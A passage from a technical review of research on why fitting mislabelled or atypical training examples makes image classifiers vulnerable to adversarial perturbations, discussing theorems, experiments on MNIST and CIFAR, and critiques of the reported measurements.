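The timing also supports this explanation. After 20 iterations of training, the network had fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, and attacks rarely succeeded. By iteration 160 it had fitted the wrong labels too, and there were many more adversarial examples, so stopping early would have avoided much of the harm.

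Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to a fraction of the full MNIST training set and trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers for 60 passes. A random label is correct one time in ten, so slightly fewer labels were wrong than the stated fraction. As the randomly labelled fraction grew, adversarial error under PGD at a fixed perturbation budget rose sharply, while clean test error rose much more slowly.

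### A law for any distribution

Paleka and Sanyal removed the assumptions about balls. In place of the special balls, their theorem uses any bounded, closed region $\mathcal{C}$ of input space and its covering number $N$, the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that cover the region. Write $\mu(\mathcal{C})$ for the share of inputs in the region. For two classes, if

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{8N}{\mu(\mathcal{C})\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

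then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least $\mu(\mathcal{C})/4$ at budget $\rho$.

The proof has to account for balls that contain both classes and for balls that contain so little data that random label errors may never land in them.

1. One of the two classes accounts for at least half of the data in the region. Ignore the other class.
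2. Cover the region with $N$ balls and discard every ball that contains less than $1/(2N)$ of the remaining class. The discarded balls contain at most half of that class between them.
3. Each ball that is left contains enough data to receive a mislabelled example with high probability.
4. Every input of that class in such a ball is within $\rho$ of the mislabelled example, so an attacker can reach it.

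The factor of one quarter comes from half of one class, which is half of the data. The more general theorem is weaker. For the 100 balls above, it requires about 737,000 examples and guarantees an adversarial risk of only 0.225.

The covering number is the main difficulty, because the number of balls needed to cover the space of possible pictures grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and MNIST pictures have 784. For a budget of 0.2, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Paleka and Sanyal estimated that the theorem needs more than $10^{784}$ training examples. This estimate is rough, since a ball of radius 0.1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is a cube with sides of 0.2, so five span each dimension and $5^{784}$, or about $10^{548}$, fill the space. Both numbers are far larger than the 50,000 or so examples with which wrong labels visibly harm networks on MNIST.

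Real pictures fill only a tiny part of that space, so the relevant covering number could be far smaller. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether this could make the theorem apply in practice. On CIFAR-10, a DenseNet121 network reached an adversarial error of 80% both with 70% label noise at a budget of 0.001 and with 10% noise at a budget of 0.004. If the data occupied $k$ dimensions, a budget four times larger should offset label noise $4^k$ times lower. Since the noise was seven times lower, $k$ would have to be about 1.4, which is implausibly low for photographs.

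The region can also be chosen to suit the data. If a single ball covered a dense cluster containing a tenth of all inputs, about 29,500 examples with 1% noise would be enough, but the guaranteed adversarial risk would be only 0.025.

### An interpolating classifier that stays robust

Without further assumptions, even a cleverer proof could not remove the requirement for a huge sample size. Paleka and Sanyal showed this with inputs distributed uniformly on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, where an input belongs to one class if its first coordinate exceeds 1/2 and to the other otherwise. Their classifier follows this rule except at the mislabelled training points, where it gives the recorded label. Its adversarial risk at any Euclidean budget below 1/4 approaches zero as $d$ grows, even with $1.01^d$ training examples and a large share of wrong labels.

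This works because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about 1.4 apart, so an attacker who can move a random input by at most 1/4 finds no training example within reach. The boundary between the classes is usually out of reach too, because most points on such a sphere have a first coordinate close to zero. For CIFAR-10 images, which have $d = 3{,}072$ values, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion.

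The basic argument is correct but can't explain the experiments alone, because it requires most inputs to be close to a mislabelled example, and in high dimensions they may be far from any. If wrong labels do cause widespread vulnerability in real networks, the networks must extend each error much farther from the mislabelled example than fitting its label requires.

### How a learner can spread the error

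Paleka and Sanyal built a small example to show how this could happen. All the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane, and the correct label depends only on whether a point is on the left or right half of the line. The attacker may move a point off the line, up to a distance $\rho$. Compare two classifiers that both fit a few wrong labels:

- One makes an exception at each mislabelled point and nowhere else. Its adversarial risk is at most proportional to $\rho$, so it is small when the budget is small.
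- The other surrounds each mislabelled point with a wrong region shaped like a T. The stem touches the line at that point only, while the wide bar of the T hangs just above the line. An attacker can push any input under the bar upwards into the wrong region.

Both classifiers have the same clean accuracy, because all the data lie on the line. But the T-shaped regions make a constant share of the inputs vulnerable after only about $1/\eta$ training examples. The difference comes from the learner's inductive bias, meaning its preference for some ways of fitting the data over others.

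Paleka and Sanyal looked for this pattern in a small neural network. They drew 50 points in three dimensions. The first coordinate ran from 0 to 1 and determined the label, the second varied moderately, and the third hardly varied at all. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units until it fitted all of them. In the plane where the data lay, only small areas around the mislabelled points were vulnerable. But 0.04 away from that plane along the third coordinate, the network gave nearly every point the same label, and on the opposite side it gave the other label. An attacker could therefore change almost any prediction by moving a point 0.04 in a direction in which the data barely vary. The pattern appeared in all three runs, but the dataset was tiny, and the T-shape illustrates what may happen in larger networks.

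Sanyal and colleagues had earlier proved a related result about how a classifier represents its inputs. Their inputs lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and the label depends on whether the sum of certain binary digits of the nearest whole number is odd. A classifier that works with those digits gives the same label across each interval, so it can't fit a wrong label inside one. With enough data, it learns the true rule and has no adversarial error for budgets below 1/4. A classifier built from arbitrary intervals can fit each wrong label with a small interval of its own. It can reach zero training error and zero clean error, but its adversarial risk is then at least 0.1. A model that can't fit the noise may therefore be more robust than a more flexible one with the same clean accuracy.

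Paleka and Sanyal conjectured that networks with one hidden layer have the harmful kind of bias, and that the number of examples required for such networks grows only polynomially with the number of input dimensions and hidden units. All these results assume random label errors. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, human errors did less harm than random errors at the same rate.

### Linear regression, where the spread can be calculated

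Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's features, and we can calculate the effect of fitting noise directly. Hao and Zhang (2024) did this in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* for models with many more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly, and they studied the set with the smallest Euclidean length. They measured risk as expected squared error, not as the probability of misclassification.

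If the weight vector has length $\|\hat\theta\|$, an attacker who may change the input by a Euclidean distance $\alpha$ can shift the prediction by $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|$. Fitting noise makes this vector longer, which increases adversarial risk. For example, a training set might have 10,000 examples with a million minor features, each with a variance of 0.0001, and random errors of variance 1 in the recorded values.

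1. Each example's minor features form a vector of length about 10, nearly perpendicular to those of the other examples.
2. To fit one example's error, the model adds a little of that example's vector to its weights. An error of 1 adds about 1/100 to the squared length of the weights.
3. Because the additions are nearly perpendicular, their squared lengths add up. With 10,000 examples the total is about 100, so the weights have a length of about 10.
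4. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all the additions, so fitting the noise changes its prediction by only about 0.1.
5. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move the input straight along the weights and change the prediction by 5.

The attacker's change is only a twentieth of the input's length, but its effect is about fifty times the typical error without an attack. Hao and Zhang proved that, under the usual conditions for benign overfitting and with noise above a certain level, standard risk goes to zero as the training set grows, while adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed limit on the size of the attacker's change. The true relationship in their model is robust because its weight vector has a fixed length.

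The problem disappears without noise, because the fitted weights are then a projection of the true weights and so can't be longer than them. This is the clearest theoretical evidence that fitted noise, and not just the large number of features, causes the vulnerability.

Ridge regression, a standard remedy for long weights, penalises their length. Hao and Zhang proved that under further conditions no penalty strength solves the problem, because either adversarial risk still diverges or standard risk falls much more slowly than it would without the penalty. They also extended the main result to very wide two-layer networks whose weights change so little in training that the networks behave almost like linear models.

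### When fitted noise does little harm

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, reached a much more favourable result. They studied adversarial training of a linear classifier on two clouds of points, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with a share $\eta$ of the labels wrong. The classifier fits every training label, yet both its clean error and its adversarial risk approach $\eta$. No classifier can do much better, because a share $\eta$ of the test labels is wrong too. The proof requires several conditions:

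- The noise rate is below a fixed constant.
- The number of dimensions is at least on the order of the square of the number of training examples.
- The two clouds are far enough apart.
- The budget is smaller than the margin between the classes.

In simulations with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels, adversarial risk depended on how fast the distance between the clouds grew with the number of dimensions $d$. When the length of $\mu$ grew as $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, the risk fell steadily towards 10% as $d$ rose. When the length grew only as $d^{0.2}$, the risk fell at first and then rose again. Training error was zero in every case. Two-layer networks showed similar trends.

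Hao and Zhang consider the two results compatible, since Chen and colleagues assume low noise. The tasks also differ, because a classifier uses only the sign of its weighted sum. Scaling up all the weights equally therefore does not change its answers, and an attack succeeds only if it moves the input across the boundary. In these simulations, two points from the same cloud in 200 dimensions are typically about 20 apart, while the attack could move an input a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1. As on the sphere, an attacker cannot reach a mislabelled example.

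Wang and colleagues extended this optimistic result from linear models to two-layer networks in 2024, according to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026). That paper studies the same question for a newer type of image network.

### The cost of interpolation for every method

Hao and Zhang analysed particular fitting methods, which leaves open whether a better one could fit noise safely. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, derived the best worst-case result that any interpolating method can achieve. The quantity to predict is a smooth function of $d$ features plus random error, and the attacker may move an input by up to $r$. For a model that fits every training value to within a tolerance $\delta$, the smallest achievable adversarial risk is, up to constant factors,

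$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} \;+\; n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} \;+\; \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx.$$

The first two terms apply to every method, interpolating or not, and depend on the smoothness $\beta$ of the true function and the number of examples $n$. Interpolation adds the last term. For an input $x$, this term takes the largest error $\xi_i$ among the training examples within the attacker's reach, subtracts the tolerance, and squares the result. This extends the basic argument about mislabelled examples to every interpolating method.

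The extra risk becomes serious once the attack budget $r$ exceeds roughly $n^{-1/d}$, the distance at which an attacker can expect to find a training example. Beyond that point, the risk of a closely fitted model no longer goes to zero as data accumulate. At slightly larger budgets it grows without limit, and the model does worse than one that always predicts zero. More training data can therefore do harm at a fixed budget, because they bring more fitted errors within the attacker's reach. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. A loose fit avoids the problem if the tolerance grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$.

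They illustrated the result by fitting a one-dimensional curve to 80 noisy training points on the interval from −2 to 2, with an attacker who could move an input by up to 0.05. The table gives median squared errors over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Fit to the training values | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smooths over the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted at the training points | Within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
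| Same, adjusted at the training points | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with unlimited weight near each training point | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods differ only at the 80 training points, so they have the same error without an attack. Under attack, the closest fit of the three has about three times the error of the smooth curve. The fourth method, which uses the same idea as the weighted vote of Belkin and colleagues, is nearly as good as the smooth curve only when there is no attack.

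Peng and Yang conclude that no deep network that interpolates noisy data can be optimally robust, whatever its architecture. This follows from their theorem for the worst case with plentiful data, but the result is less informative for images because the threshold depends so strongly on the number of dimensions. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 features, $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is about 0.03. Peng and Yang note that more dimensions can help, since they leave more room between training examples. Their theorem would apply to real images only if the images effectively varied in far fewer dimensions.

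### Vulnerability without wrong labels

Correcting every label would not make a standard network robust. If the CIFAR-10 training set has the same error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in the test set, about 270 of its 50,000 pictures are mislabelled. Very few test pictures can be within eight levels of one of those 270 in every pixel value, yet an attacker can defeat a standard network on practically every test picture.

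Sanyal and colleagues named another cause of vulnerability, which is that standard training tends to find boundaries too simple to be robust. Their example uses correctly labelled data in small discs along a diagonal. A straight line can separate the two classes perfectly, but it has to pass very close to some of the discs. Any straight line with no clean error has an adversarial risk above 0.0005 at perturbation budgets above 0.02. A staircase-shaped boundary can stay far enough from every disc to have no adversarial error at budgets up to about 0.145. The lower bound on the straight line's risk is tiny, so the example proves that the effect exists but not that it is large.

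Sanyal and colleagues found the same tendency in small neural networks trained on two-dimensional patches of correctly labelled points. The networks' decision boundaries were simpler than a nearest-neighbour classifier's and ran much closer to the data.

The researchers also tried to improve robustness by training networks on more detailed labels. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into broader groups. They trained one ResNet-50 to predict the groups directly and another, on the same images, to predict the 100 classes, then added up the second network's outputs within each group. The second network had lower adversarial error on the groups at every attack budget they tried.

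## Which examples adversarial training fits and which it leaves misclassified

If fitting wrong labels makes a network vulnerable, adversarial training may improve robustness partly by not fitting them. Sanyal and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set. A network trained in the standard way fitted every label. An adversarially trained network, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, misclassified 997 training pictures, 994 of which had been given random labels.

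Almost all of the network's errors were therefore on suspect labels, but it still fitted most of them. About 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures received random labels. One in ten of these was right by chance, which leaves about 8,100 wrong labels, and the network fitted roughly seven-eighths of those. Sanyal and colleagues describe robust training as ignoring label noise, which overstates this result.

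They also inspected the training images that adversarially trained and TRADES networks misclassified on the original MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found several with clearly wrong labels. Standard training had fitted all of these labels. They inspected only the robust networks' errors, so they couldn't tell how many other wrong labels those networks had fitted.

### Rare pictures with correct labels

Adversarial training also leaves some correctly labelled pictures misclassified. Sanyal and colleagues looked for pairs of similar training and test pictures that a standard network classified correctly and a robust network got wrong. For each misclassified test picture, they took the ten misclassified training pictures with the most influence on it and searched them by eye for a close match. They found such pairs in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the training pictures looked unlike the rest of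 their class. They picked the pairs by hand, so the pairs show that this happens but not how often.

On CIFAR-10, the training pictures that only the adversarially trained network misclassified tended to have higher memorisation scores than their class as a whole. The test pictures it misclassified tended to depend more on particular training pictures than the average test picture did. But mislabelled pictures have high memorisation scores too, so the scores alone can't show how many of the misclassified training pictures had correct labels.

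Sanyal and colleagues report the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained, apparently on CIFAR-10, against adversarial perturbations of different Euclidean lengths.

| Clean accuracy | Standard training | $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 | $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |
| Training set | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |

At the largest budget, the network misclassifies about 7,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, even with no attack. Judging by the test set's label error rate, about 270 of the training labels are probably wrong, so at least 96% of the misclassified pictures should be correctly labelled. Training accuracy and test accuracy fall by almost the same amount, about 14 percentage points. Most of the lost clean accuracy therefore seems to come from pictures that the network never fits, rather than from a wider gap between training and test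 performance.

Sanyal and colleagues reproduced the effect without any wrong labels. They scattered points evenly over circles of different sizes in a plane and gave all the points in a circle the same label. Standard training classified every circle correctly, but its boundary ran very close to many of the circles. Adversarial training kept the boundary farther from the large circles and misclassified some of the small ones. A small circle contains few points, so misclassifying it adds little to the average loss that training minimizes, while moving the boundary away from a large circle protects many points.

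### Counting the steps to a wrong answer

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, used the attack itself to find suspect examples. They counted how many PGD steps it takes to make the network disagree with an example's recorded label:

$$\kappa(x,y) = \min\{\,t : f(x^t) \neq y\,\}.$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps. If the network's prediction already differs from the label before the attack, $\kappa$ is 0. If the attack never succeeds, $\kappa$ is the maximum number of steps, which was 10 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for MNIST. An example near the boundary of its labelled class should need few steps to cross it.

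The step count is only a rough measure of distance. On CIFAR-10, each step changed a pixel value by about 1.8 levels, and the total change was limited to about eight, so five steps in one direction reach the limit. Beyond five steps, a higher count mostly means that a harmful change was harder to find.

Zhu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong, and plotted the distribution of $\kappa$ at five points during training. Mislabelled pictures mostly had low $\kappa$ and correctly labelled ones high $\kappa$. The ordinary loss on unperturbed pictures also separated the two groups when the wrong labels were random, but less clearly.

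The difference was larger for pair-flipping noise, in which the wrong labels in each class all come from one other class. With 40% of labels flipped this way, the two groups' losses overlapped heavily, but $\kappa$ still separated them. This is probably because the network learns the proportions of the labels. If it gives a picture a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog, the loss is 0.51 for the label "cat" and 0.92 for the label "dog", which are fairly close. But the network predicts "cat", so $\kappa$ is 0 for every such picture labelled "dog".

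Zhu and colleagues plot these results but give no detection rates, so $\kappa$ is hard to compare with detectors such as area under the margin. As with other such measures, a low count can mean either a wrong label or an atypical picture. A deer against a confusing background had a count of 2 out of 10, and an oddly shaped 8 had a count of 14 out of 40, while pictures with the highest counts were standard views of their class.

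### How neighbouring pictures smooth over a wrong label

Zhu and colleagues attribute the low counts to what they call smoothing. Correctly labelled pictures usually outnumber the mislabelled ones around them, and adversarial training fits each picture's label across the whole neighbourhood around it, which leaves little room for a separate region with the wrong label.

They illustrated this with 23 points in a square, two of them mislabelled. Standard training made a small island of wrong predictions around each mislabelled point. Under adversarial training, the islands shrank as the number of attack steps rose from one to four, and disappeared at four. Each step covered 0.02 and the budget was 0.08, so extra steps also let the attack reach farther. The islands may have disappeared because the attack reached farther, not because it was better at finding harmful changes.

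On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured the network's uncertainty, as entropy, at 100 random points around each mislabelled training picture. Under standard training, the average entropy dropped quickly after 60 passes through the data, so the network was becoming confident around those pictures, whereas under adversarial training the entropy stayed high. This fits the smoothing account, but adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident everywhere. The same measurement around correctly labelled pictures would show whether the effect is specific to wrong labels.

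Training accuracy is more direct evidence. After 100 passes, standard training had fitted correct and wrong labels about equally well, whereas adversarial training still had much lower accuracy on wrong labels than on correct ones. This gap appeared at every noise rate, with both types of noise and in networks of 10 to 34 layers. It was larger for clean images than for attacked ones, and larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, in which the network seems to have fitted most of the wrong labels.

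### Networks that fit random labels under attack

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that a network can fit isolated wrong labels and resist attacks on the same pictures, though smoothing might suggest otherwise. They gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random label and trained a Wide ResNet, which has many more units per layer than an ordinary ResNet, at a budget of 8/255. When trained with TRADES, the network gave the random label for 99.80% of clean training pictures and 99.55% of attacked ones.

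Ordinary adversarial training with PGD failed to converge on the same data, although both it and TRADES reached almost 100% clean and robust training accuracy with the true labels. The methods also differed in this way on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other network designs, and with a Euclidean budget of 1.0, though TRADES fell somewhat short of 100% on SVHN.

Dong and colleagues traced the difference to the order in which the methods learn. TRADES uses the recorded label only on the clean picture. During its first 25 passes through the training data, clean training accuracy rose while robust training accuracy did not. The network fitted the clean pictures first, and later learned to give the same answer for slightly altered versions of each one. PGD training has to fit the attacked pictures from the start, and these change whenever the network's parameters change.

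They expressed this instability as a bound. Write $J$ for the worst-case loss on a picture, $L$ for its clean loss, and $K$ for a limit on how fast the gradient of $L$ changes as the picture changes. For any two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\|_2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\|_2 + 2\epsilon K.$$

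When the two parameter settings are almost identical, the first term on the right is close to zero but $2\epsilon K$ is not. The bound therefore allows the gradient to jump after a tiny update, and allows larger jumps at a larger budget. It does not show that such jumps occur, but Dong and colleagues measured the gradient near the starting parameters and found that it changed abruptly in PGD training and much more smoothly in TRADES.

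Their best evidence is a repair. They trained on a mixture of the clean and worst-case losses,

$$(1-\gamma)\,L(f(x),y) + \gamma \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y),$$

and raised $\gamma$ gradually from 0 to 1. By the end, this is exactly ordinary adversarial training, and it now fitted the random labels. The network had enough capacity all along, but PGD training couldn't find suitable parameters from a random start.

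Completely random labels are an extreme case because there is no correctly labelled majority to offset the errors. Dong and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. PGD training still failed to fit the training set at a noise rate of 80%. At lower rates it succeeded, but only after test accuracy had peaked.

Results on ordinary datasets also count against the claim that adversarial training does not fit wrong labels. Xu and colleagues report that a ResNet18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 reached over 99% clean accuracy and 85% robust accuracy on its training set. If 5.85% of the training labels are wrong, as in the test set, there are about 2,900 wrong labels. The network misclassified fewer than 500 unperturbed training images, so it must have fitted at least 2,400 of those wrong labels.

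### Whether the findings can be reconciled

The table compares how much of the training set each network fitted. The budgets are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm except where marked.

| Training set | Network and method | Budget | Clean training accuracy | Robust training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 15% random labels | Convolutional network, PGD | 0.3 | 98.3% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, original labels | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.0 ($\ell_2$) | 86.03% | not reported |
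| CIFAR-100, original labels | ResNet18, PGD | 8/255 | over 99% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | Wide ResNet, PGD | 8/255 | 100% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels random | Wide ResNet, PGD | 8/255 | did not converge | did not converge |
| CIFAR-10, all labels random | Wide ResNet, TRADES | 8/255 | 99.80% | 99.55% |

A larger perturbation budget makes training examples harder to fit. Lee and colleagues argue from theory and experiments that hard examples become more difficult to learn as the budget grows. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, PGD training could fit completely random labels at 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above, while TRADES could still fit them at 16/255. At 32/255, neither method came close to 100% robust training accuracy, even with the true labels.

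But the budget doesn't explain why the ResNet-50 left 14% of its training pictures misclassified. Dong and colleagues used the same Euclidean budget of 1.0, and their TRADES network fitted even random labels, which should be much harder. Their PGD-trained network also fitted almost all of its training pictures with the true labels and a budget of 8/255.

Network size accounts for some of the variation. On CIFAR-100, moving from a ResNet-18 to the Wide ResNet raised robust training accuracy from 85% to 99%, while training accuracy on clean pictures had little room to improve. But a ResNet-50, though larger than a ResNet-18, fitted less of its training set, and even much larger networks didn't help PGD training fit random labels. Size may also have more effect on how many examples stay hard than on which ones do. When Dong and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 training pictures by their loss under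 attack, the rankings from a Wide ResNet and a ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.85 for two networks of the same design.

The choice of dataset makes the conflict worse. Xu and colleagues classify about 40% of CIFAR-100 training pictures as atypical, compared with just over 10% in CIFAR-10. Both of their networks fitted nearly all the clean atypical pictures, and one fitted about 80% of the attacked ones and the other about 100%, even though training errors should be far more common on CIFAR-100 if adversarial training simply left atypical pictures unfitted.

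Training length is a better explanation. Xu and colleagues trained for 200 passes, and their networks fitted many of the atypical pictures only after about the hundredth. Zhu and colleagues stopped at 100 passes, when accuracy on wrong labels was low but rising slowly. Their network might have fitted many more of those labels with another 100 passes. The change can also be sudden. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks suddenly become very confident on certain attacked training examples at about the time robust overfitting begins.

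Late fitting of this kind also occurs in a simplified network analysed theoretically in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The network is trained on two-class data in which a small share of examples lack any feature it can learn. After enough adversarial training, it fits at least some of these examples through their random noise. Its robust training error approaches zero, but its robust test error is about one half or higher, no better than guessing.

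None of these experiments isolates the effect of training length. The learning rate also falls during training, and Zhu and colleagues used much higher noise rates than CIFAR-100 is likely to contain. Still, most of the results are consistent with adversarial training delaying the fitting of rare and mislabelled examples without reliably preventing it. The ResNet-50 results show that this delay can leave a network still misclassifying thousands of correctly labelled training pictures when training ends.

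Data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training pictures, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, can preserve some of the difference in how well a network fits true and random labels. Most adversarial training uses both, but Dong and colleagues obtained their 99.55% on random labels without either. When they added both to TRADES, clean training accuracy on random labels stayed at 99.25%, but robust training accuracy dropped to 69.62%, compared with 97.28% on true labels with the same settings. Dong and colleagues conclude that the two measures do not significantly affect a network's ability to memorise attacked pictures, but a fall of 30 percentage points is substantial. A network adversarially trained with both measures can thus fit a wrong label on a clean picture but give a different answer when the picture is attacked.

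## How atypical examples affect adversarially trained classifiers

Given enough training, an adversarially trained network can fit most of the atypical images in its training set. In standard training, fitting these images helps the network classify the few test images that resemble them. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments with adversarial training, fitting atypical images raised clean accuracy on similar test images but hardly changed robust accuracy, and it made the network worse at classifying typical images.

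### Atypical test pictures gain mostly clean accuracy

Xu and colleagues sorted the training pictures by memorisation scores from standard training, counting those above 0.15 as atypical and those below 0.02 as typical. They used influence to build matching test sets. A test picture is atypical if an atypical training picture strongly raises the chance that a network labels it correctly, and typical if no single training picture does.

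As adversarial training continued and the network fitted more of the atypical training images, clean accuracy on atypical test images rose to about 40%. Robust accuracy on them stayed near 10%, even though a ResNet18 eventually fitted about 80% of the attacked atypical training images.

Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a picture that a network misclassifies without an attack can't count towards its robust accuracy. But only about a quarter of the correct answers on atypical test pictures stayed correct under attack, compared with about half on typical ones, where the same kind of network reached 85% clean and 44% robust accuracy.

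The choice of test pictures also favours this result. Each atypical test picture was chosen because a training picture raised *clean* accuracy on it in standard networks, so the selection itself produces some of the clean gain. No test pictures were chosen because a training example raised robust accuracy on them. A fairer test would compute influence under attack, using adversarially trained networks, and check whether any pairs of training and test pictures show a robust gain.

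### Why one example may be too few

Xu and colleagues suggest that robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, but a rare subpopulation supplies only one or two. A simple calculation shows that the difference can be large.

Suppose each picture has 3,072 values, which average 1 in one class and −1 in the other. Noise with a standard deviation of 5.3 hides this difference at any single value. To train the classifier, we flip the signs of the second class's examples and average all the examples. The classifier then multiplies each value of a new picture by the corresponding value of that average, adds up the products, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. An attacker may change each value of the picture by up to 0.5.

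| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

One example is enough for clean accuracy because slight agreement on each of 3,072 values adds up to a clear answer. But the weights of a classifier built from one example are mostly noise, and an attacker can shift every value against its weight. Averaging more examples reduces the noise, which gives the attacker less to exploit.

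Real atypical pictures aren't this isolated, since an odd plate still shares some features with other plates. But if the explanation is right, adding more pictures of the same rare kind should raise robust accuracy on that kind.

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 by Lee and colleagues also suggest that networks learn little about robustness from hard pictures. They first trained networks adversarially with and without the 5,000 hardest training pictures. Robust accuracy on these pictures was as high as 100% when they were in the training set and 0% when they were left out, so training on the other 45,000 pictures did not help the network classify them under attack. Easy pictures kept substantial robust accuracy when left out. The 0% is less surprising given that Lee and colleagues had picked the hardest pictures for being misclassified through much of training.

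In the other experiment, Lee and colleagues avoided that problem by testing on ordinary test pictures. They trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or only the 10,000 hardest pictures.

| Training pictures | Standard training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

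In standard training, the two sets were almost equally useful. Under adversarial training, the network trained only on hard pictures had a robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. Both sets are the same size, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. Some of the hardest pictures presumably have wrong labels, but standard training on the same pictures and labels reached 77.60% accuracy, so wrong labels can't be the main reason either.

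### Typical test pictures lose accuracy

Xu and colleagues also compared adversarially trained ResNet18 networks with and without the atypical images in the training set. On typical test images, clean accuracy was 92% without the atypical training images and 85% with them, while robust accuracy was 52% without them and 44% with them. Networks given standard training showed no such loss when the atypical images were included.

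The effect on overall accuracy depends on the mix of typical and atypical pictures in the test set. If a third of the CIFAR-100 test set behaved like the typical pictures and the rest like the atypical ones, the network would score about 55% clean and 21% robust, close to the 54.1% and 21.4% that Rice and colleagues measured at the end of adversarial training. On this rough split, recovering the lost accuracy on typical pictures would add two or three points to each overall figure. But if leaving out the atypical pictures during training halved clean accuracy on atypical test pictures, from 40% to 20%, overall clean accuracy would fall by about 13 points. Removing every atypical picture would then reduce clean accuracy more than it helped. Xu and colleagues' remedy targets only the harmful ones.

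### The plate and the apple

Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to harmful atypical examples, such as an apple-like plate that may teach a network to classify apples as plates. Standard training fits the same image with the same label, so it isn't obvious why this should happen only in adversarial training. A likely reason is that the two kinds of training leave the network different features to use. A standard network can distinguish the plate from an apple by a faint texture or a few unusual pixels, and it can attach the label "plate" to those details without changing how it represents apples. An adversarially trained network can't rely on such details, because the attacker can erase or imitate any that are smaller than the perturbation budget. The network is left with coarse shape and colour, in which the plate resembles an apple. To fit the plate, it has to treat round, red things as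 more plate-like, which affects how it classifies every apple.

Xu and colleagues support this account with a measurement inside the network. A quantity they call cosine distance falls from 0.66 to 0.59, which they take as a sign that fitting the atypical pictures blurs the line between the confused classes. However, the formula they print is

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two internal representations, written as lists of numbers. This is cosine *similarity*, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Cosine distance is one minus this value.

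The conclusion depends on whether the reported numbers are similarities or distances. If they are similarities, the representations moved apart, with the angle between them growing from about 49 to 54 degrees. If they are distances and the formula is a misprint, the representations moved closer together, with the angle shrinking from about 70 to 66 degrees. The change is small either way. The numbers alone can't show which quantity was computed, so without the code or a correction, the measurement shouldn't count as evidence for the look-alike explanation.

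The accuracy results don't depend on this measurement, but they show only that accuracy on typical pictures falls when atypical ones are added to the training set. Look-alikes are one of several possible reasons.

### Other reasons for the loss

Leaving out the atypical pictures removes about 20,000 of the 50,000 in the CIFAR-100 training set. Smaller training sets usually make a network worse, which would reduce the improvement that Xu and colleagues saw. But adversarial training demands more of a network's capacity, so a ResNet18 might do better on typical pictures simply because it has fewer pictures to fit. That would also explain why standard training shows no loss. Separating the effect of having fewer pictures from the effect of removing atypical ones would require an experiment that removes the same number at random.

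Some of the benefit of leaving out atypical pictures may also come from removing wrong labels. If roughly one in seven of these pictures is mislabelled, as the test set's error rate suggests, leaving them all out removes nearly 3,000 wrong labels.

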